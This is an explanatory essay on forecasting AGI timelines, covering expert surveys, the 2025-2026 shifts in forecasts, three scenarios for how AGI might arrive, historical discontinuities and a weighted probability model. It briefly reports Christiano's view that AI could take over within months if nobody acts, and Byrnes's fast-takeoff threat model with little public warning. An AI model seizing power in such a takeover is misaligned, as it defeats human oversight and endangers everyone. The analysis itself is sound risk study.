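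AI Impacts' surveys show that wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. In 2023 it asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two should happen at nearly the same time, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the median forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

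The choice of respondents can shift a median forecast as much as the choice of definition. Epoch AI's respondents considered nearly the same milestone as the first group of researchers, machines that are better and cheaper than people at every task, and half expected it by 2030. Their milestone was at least as demanding as the institute's, which leaves out physical work, but their median was about 20 years earlier. Most came from an AI newsletter's readers and followers, who are more likely than other people to expect AGI soon.

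Across all the questions in the institute's first surveys, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, so the range of dates would still be wide even if every expert agreed.

Despite these problems, forecasts have clearly moved earlier over several years. The median forecast for machines that can do every task was 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Their 2026 answers imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) that a majority of the panel will affirm this by 2047.

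### Longer in 2025, shorter in 2026

Within those years, people who follow AI closely shortened their timelines after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, then lengthened them during 2025, as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts. The gains from reasoning models seemed to carry over to other work less than people had hoped, agents were unreliable, and the public considered GPT-5 a flop. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. *AI 2027*'s forecasters also lengthened their timelines that year.

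They shortened their timelines again in April 2026 and by much more in November. Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed the lack of continual learning, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Häggström (2026) reports in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, thinks AI could plausibly take over within six to 12 months if nobody acts, though Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is.

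Measured progress was much steadier than opinion about it. Wiblin points out that GPT-5 was right on the existing capability trend when people were calling it a disappointment. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at roughly the same rate since reasoning models arrived. A forecaster who had extended that trend would have had little reason to lengthen their timeline in autumn 2025 and shorten it again by spring.

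That makes it look as if forecasters were reacting to the latest models and to one another. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November changes were corrections that people should have made months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He also worries that some people have gone too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli initially endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with his position, partly because extra compute for experiments might explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If it does, some of these dates will move later again.

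Some of the movement in forecasts was justified, though. In mid-2025 sceptics had good reason to doubt an early date for AGI, because agents failed at simple jobs and AI had produced no important new mathematics. Neither reason applies now. AI still performs poorly at running real businesses, but this is weaker evidence against an early date because AI might automate research before it can manage a café. With the strongest reasons to rule out 2027 or 2028 gone, forecasters should give those years a higher probability, but this doesn't make them the most likely ones.

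In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, so its forecast will soon be due. Redwood Research examined the prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and was sceptical. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI includes intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI now clearly meets that standard for proving theorems, but anyone judging the forecast would have to decide how many other disciplines make up "most", and whether a system that can't yet choose good research measures without help matches a Nobel winner in any of them.

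## Predictability compared across the three scenarios

Forecasters have predicted some benchmark scores well and breakthroughs in mathematics badly, so it makes little sense to call AI progress as a whole predictable or unpredictable. Someone who uses those words about AGI could mean any of four things:

- The date: how narrow a range of years a forecaster can justify for AGI.
- The pace: how accurately a forecaster can predict AI's improvement over the next few years.
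- The order: whether forecasters know which abilities AI will gain before others.
- The warning: how long before the decisive step people outside the company responsible can see it coming.

The decisive step is whatever turns a limited AI into AGI, such as a final training run or a switch to a new method. A scenario can do well on one of these questions and badly on another:

| | Scaling suffices | Scaling plus a few new ideas | New paradigm |
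|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Most likely before compute growth slows around 2030, otherwise uncertain by decades | Uncertain by about a decade | Uncertain by many decades |
| Pace | Fair forecasts a year ahead, unless AI takes over research | Fair forecasts between new ideas, with a jump of a year or two when one arrives | Fair forecasts for LLMs, hardly any for their replacement |
| Order | Tasks with checkable answers first | The same, until a new idea makes other tasks trainable | Unknown, and many abilities might arrive together |
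| Warning | Years of general warning, perhaps only months for the step itself | Several months to a year or so | Anything from almost none to several years |

### Scaling, with or without new ideas

If scaling suffices, forecasters can extend existing trends, but the trends sometimes change. According to figures in *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. Someone who extended the older rate for two years would have expected a ninefold rise instead of a hundredfold one, and would have predicted the hundredfold rise about two years too late. That is a small error in a forecast of AGI but a large one in a plan for next year. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss also began to fall much faster in 2026. gw thinks public information largely explains the change, and if so, an attentive outsider could have predicted it.

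Forecasters have a better idea of the order in which AI will learn to do different tasks, because the recent acceleration that Epoch AI found was mostly in tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised when models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. In the middle scenario, however, a new idea can change the order. In 2023 language models could write a passable essay but failed at hard mathematics. Three years later they can prove theorems, though they can't run a café at a profit. If someone finds a way to train models for jobs with slow feedback, the order will change again.

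Trends give the public years of general warning but much less notice of any particular step. Progress at Anthropic sped up around October 2025, and METR published its independent estimate of the speedup 13 months later, without most of the supporting evidence. Companies could give earlier warning by publishing their models' losses, but Kaplan notes that they rarely share such data. Pachocki had to weigh the need for shared safety measures against the risk of revealing OpenAI's progress to competitors. Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve, so the warnings may become vaguer as AGI approaches.

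New ideas probably come with less notice, because companies keep them secret. Useful coding agents arrived 14 months after o1-preview, so anyone who immediately understood what reasoning models would lead to had about a year to prepare.

If scaling succeeds, it could also become less predictable, because AI that does AI research changes the pace of its own improvement. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for Anthropic as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so one year there now brings about as much progress as 16 months to three years did before.

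Davidson took METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. Someone who agrees with him can be more confident than a year ago about when AI will automate research, and still have little idea how fast AI will progress in the year after that.

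### A sudden takeoff from an obscure method

If AGI needs a new paradigm, forecasters can still extend LLM trends, but those trends may have little to do with AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes how little warning people might then get. "Foom" is an old nickname for AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.

Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes mostly from one fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. The instructions for building a brain fit in the small human genome, and people with brains that evolved on the African savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. An AI with that kind of algorithm wouldn't need separate engineering for each job. It could work out robotics or industrial design for itself, as a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, so there would be little reason to ask which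 abilities come first.

He also expects such an AI to need very little computing power, and guesses that it could reach human level from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics chip. That would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022. In practice, researchers would probably use ten or more data-centre chips, and training would take a couple of weeks.

The lack of warning follows from how the system would learn. LLMs imitate human writing, so they became useful early, but Byrnes thinks imitation limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would come before it could do anything LLMs couldn't, and until then few people would notice it. After that, Byrnes guesses, superintelligence would take only 0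 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. That research would last two years at most, and possibly only a single training run. The developers might never release a product, because they wouldn't need revenue to buy chips and could spend their time improving the system.

Byrnes is much less specific about the date, which he puts at "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025. If he is right, people will wait an unknown number of years and then have almost no time to react.

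LLMs have improved steadily for years, which seems to be evidence against such a fast finish. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) cites three estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every six to eight months. But Byrnes argues that these gains depend on LLMs' reliance on data and compute, so they wouldn't carry over to a brain-like system.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that a weaker version of the new method would come first, probably on a large and expensive cluster, and that developers could combine it with LLMs. That system could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter adds that LLMs also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, yet they took many years to develop. Chess and Go programs also took years to improve from the level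 of ordinary players to that of champions. Even AlphaZero would need perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled player's level to far above the best human's.

That last figure would slow things down only if the first working version were expensive. Three hundred gaming chips are cheap, and any leading company could supply them immediately. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much compute an early, inefficient version would need. Byrnes defends his estimate in another essay.

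Past improvements suggest that scale would matter. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the last decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations that help more as training runs grow. Most of the innovations tested help about equally at every size, but these account for less than a tenth of the total gain. If the next paradigm resembles those that help more at scale, someone with ten chips could test the right idea and see nothing special. Only a company with a large cluster would find out what it could do. That makes a surprise from a small group less likely, but the public might get no more warning, because the company could go from an unremarkable small test to a very capable model in one large run.

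Events since 2025 have weakened another part of Byrnes's case. He expected LLMs to remain ordinary research tools like Google, but METR's estimate suggests they are already much more than that at Anthropic. He also compared the missing learning algorithm to a famous mathematical problem whose solution might be simple but hard to find. AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics, so it might also help find the algorithm.

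### Continuing from where language models stop

Scott Alexander expects a much smoother transition. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he argues that past paradigms let scaling continue after an older method had stopped improving with more compute. LLMs still improve with scale, so the leading companies have no reason to risk replacing them. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had. Progress would then resume where it had stopped, at about the same rate. The best forecast would therefore be to extend the LLM trend, whether or not LLMs themselves reach AGI.

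That would make the new-paradigm scenario nearly as predictable as scaling, but only if one of the existing proposals works. If none does, the confusion could last for years. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's own point that companies could quickly give a new method enough compute for a model the size of a human brain. A method that uses compute better than LLMs do and quickly gets that much of it should jump ahead of the old trend. It would stay on the trend only if developers needed years to learn how to use that much compute effectively.

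Reasoning models are the closest thing to a test of Alexander's view. Developers built them on LLMs, so they started at the level LLMs had already reached, but progress then sped up. A replacement for LLMs would have no such base model, so it could start well behind LLMs and suddenly overtake them, which is closer to what Byrnes describes.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) gives a rough idea of how often technologies improve suddenly. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions, many in answer to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They ended up with data on 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors.

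They compared each new data point with the value the earlier trend implied, and expressed the difference in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a record has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years large. They also judged which jumps were robust, meaning clear breaks from a well-established trend.

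| | Jumps of more than 10 years | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Nearly a third of the trends had a large and robust jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The clearest cases include the first nuclear weapons, which put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend.

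Jumps were much rarer in measures of how well a product did its main job. The six such measures averaged 0.3 jumps per trend, none of them large, while single features of products, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6. The sample's two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years. These results suggest that a leap in general ability would be unusual, but two AI trends are limited evidence, and the image recognition trend covers only three years.

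The ten-year criterion also suits slow technologies better than AI. At tenfold growth a year, a ten-year jump in time horizons would be a ten-billion-fold increase. The first reasoning models put the frontier about a year and a half ahead of its old trend, so they wouldn't have counted. If AGI is three years away on the current trend, a company could get there in a month without a jump that AI Impacts would count. The study is therefore good evidence against a leap of many decades, but not against the much smaller leap that a sudden arrival of AGI might require.

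It also gives reason to doubt that progress would continue at the same rate after a paradigm change. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before physicists found a new class of materials, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Annual gains in the airspeed record increased from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Superconductors also show how short the warning can be. The first of the new materials, in 1986, was 26 years ahead of trend, and one discovered the following year made a jump of 140 years.

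### A confident date without a known path

Someone could be almost sure that AGI is far off without knowing how anyone will build it. In the same way, we can be almost sure that no crewed ship will reach another star by 2050 without knowing what kind of ship eventually might.

An argument of this kind came up in the debate between Tsvi and Abram Demski. Demski could suggest a fix for each LLM weakness that Tsvi named. A listener, Mateusz, compared this to whack-a-mole and said that Demski should expect further weaknesses that nobody had identified yet. If human intelligence depends on many separate things, people may take a long time to work them all out. Demski replied that researchers who fail to improve an AI can try again. They also don't have to fix every weakness themselves, because an AI that was good enough at research could take over the job.

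Mateusz's argument supports a late date only if there are many unknown weaknesses and AI can't do much to fix them. But nobody can count weaknesses that haven't been identified. The starship forecast relies on known distances and speeds, while sceptics about AGI have no comparable measure of how much work remains. They could in principle justify a confident late date, but only with better evidence than they have given so far.

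### Combining the scenarios in one forecast

Demski admits that his timelines depend on whom he has been talking to. After he talks with Tsvi, his median for superintelligence is decades away, and after he talks with Daniel Kokotajlo, it is less than ten years. A steadier approach is to average the scenarios:

P(AGI by year *t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + *w*₃*F*₃(*t*)

Each *w* is the probability, or weight, that the forecaster gives to one scenario, and the three weights add up to 1. Each *F*(*t*) is the chance of AGI by year *t* if that scenario is true. The numbers in this example are only an illustration, and they start from the end of 2026:

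- If scaling suffices, the chance of AGI is 20% a year through 2030 and 10% a year after that, because compute grows more slowly.
- If AGI needs a few new ideas, it needs two. They arrive at random, one every four years on average, and development takes two more years.
- If AGI needs a new paradigm, the search follows the waiting-time formula for an idea as important as deep learning, and development takes three more years.

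| Scenario | Weight now | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2040 | Weight at end of 2031 if there is still no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 35% | 59% | 86% | 19% |
| Scaling plus a few new ideas | 35% | 9% | 80% | 42% |
| New paradigm | 30% | 6% | 41% | 39% |
| Combined | 100% | 26% | 70% | 100% |

About four fifths of the 26% chance by 2030 comes from the scaling scenario, so that figure depends heavily on the weights. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, the chance of AGI is 38% by 2030 and 76% by 2040. With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, it is 12% by 2030 and 57% by 2040. Disagreement about the method therefore changes the 2030 figure about threefold, but the 2040 figure by only about a third.

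To update the weights after five years without AGI, the forecaster multiplies each weight by its scenario's chance of producing no AGI in that time. These chances are 37%, 83% and 89%. For scaling, the product is 0.35 × 0.37, or 0.13. The other two products are 0.29 and 0.27, so scaling's share of the total would fall from 35% to 19%. Five years without AGI would hardly help the forecaster choose between the other two scenarios. The chance of AGI by the end of 2040 would fall from 70% to 57%.

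This calculation assumes that development continues normally. If governments had paused it for most of the five years, the absence of AGI would be much weaker evidence against scaling, because a pause would have delayed AGI even if scaling was enough.

### What would shift the weights

Forecasters can also change the weights sooner. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, lists signs that AGI could be only a few years away. Its author expected such a path to bring major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and nearly all in 2026.

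Several of the signs have appeared: reasoning models kept improving, agents became useful for programming, and spending on data centres kept growing fast. In the author's slow scenario, people would still be waiting for useful agents well past 2030, and AI would only double the speed of the researchers looking for breakthroughs. METR's estimate suggests that researchers at Anthropic have already passed that point. But AI is still less reliable on work that can't be checked automatically. The author thought that AGI within three or four years would need a breakthrough as important as reasoning models every year, and no company has announced an obvious one since 2024. Fast progress without such breakthroughs is some evidence for scaling over the middle scenario.

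Most of the listed signs are better at separating early dates from late ones than at separating methods. Spending on data centres, for example, could keep growing in all three scenarios. An observation changes the weights only if it is more likely in one scenario than in another:

| Observation | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|
| An LLM learns a new job over several months as well as a person does, using only notes and a longer context window | Raises scaling |
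| A new training stage makes models good at jobs with slow feedback | Raises the middle scenario |
| Scores stop rising while compute keeps growing | Lowers scaling and raises the other two |
| Scores stop rising after compute stops growing | Changes little |
| A leading company moves most of its research away from LLMs | Raises the new paradigm |
| A small system unrelated to LLMs does useful intellectual work that they can't do | Raises the new paradigm sharply |

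Suppose a forecaster thinks the first observation has a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028 if scaling suffices, 30% in the middle scenario and 5% if AGI needs a new paradigm. If it happens by then, the weights on the three scenarios change from 35%, 35% and 30% to 59%, 36% and 5%. If it doesn't, they change to 25%, 35% and 40%.

The last observation in the table would be very informative, but it might come too late to be useful. If Byrnes is right, it would come at most two years before superintelligence, and the developers might keep it secret. He expects that until then the method will look like probabilistic programming does today, a field that most people ignore but that has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. Forecasters who wanted earlier notice would have to follow many such fields, most of which would not lead to AGI.
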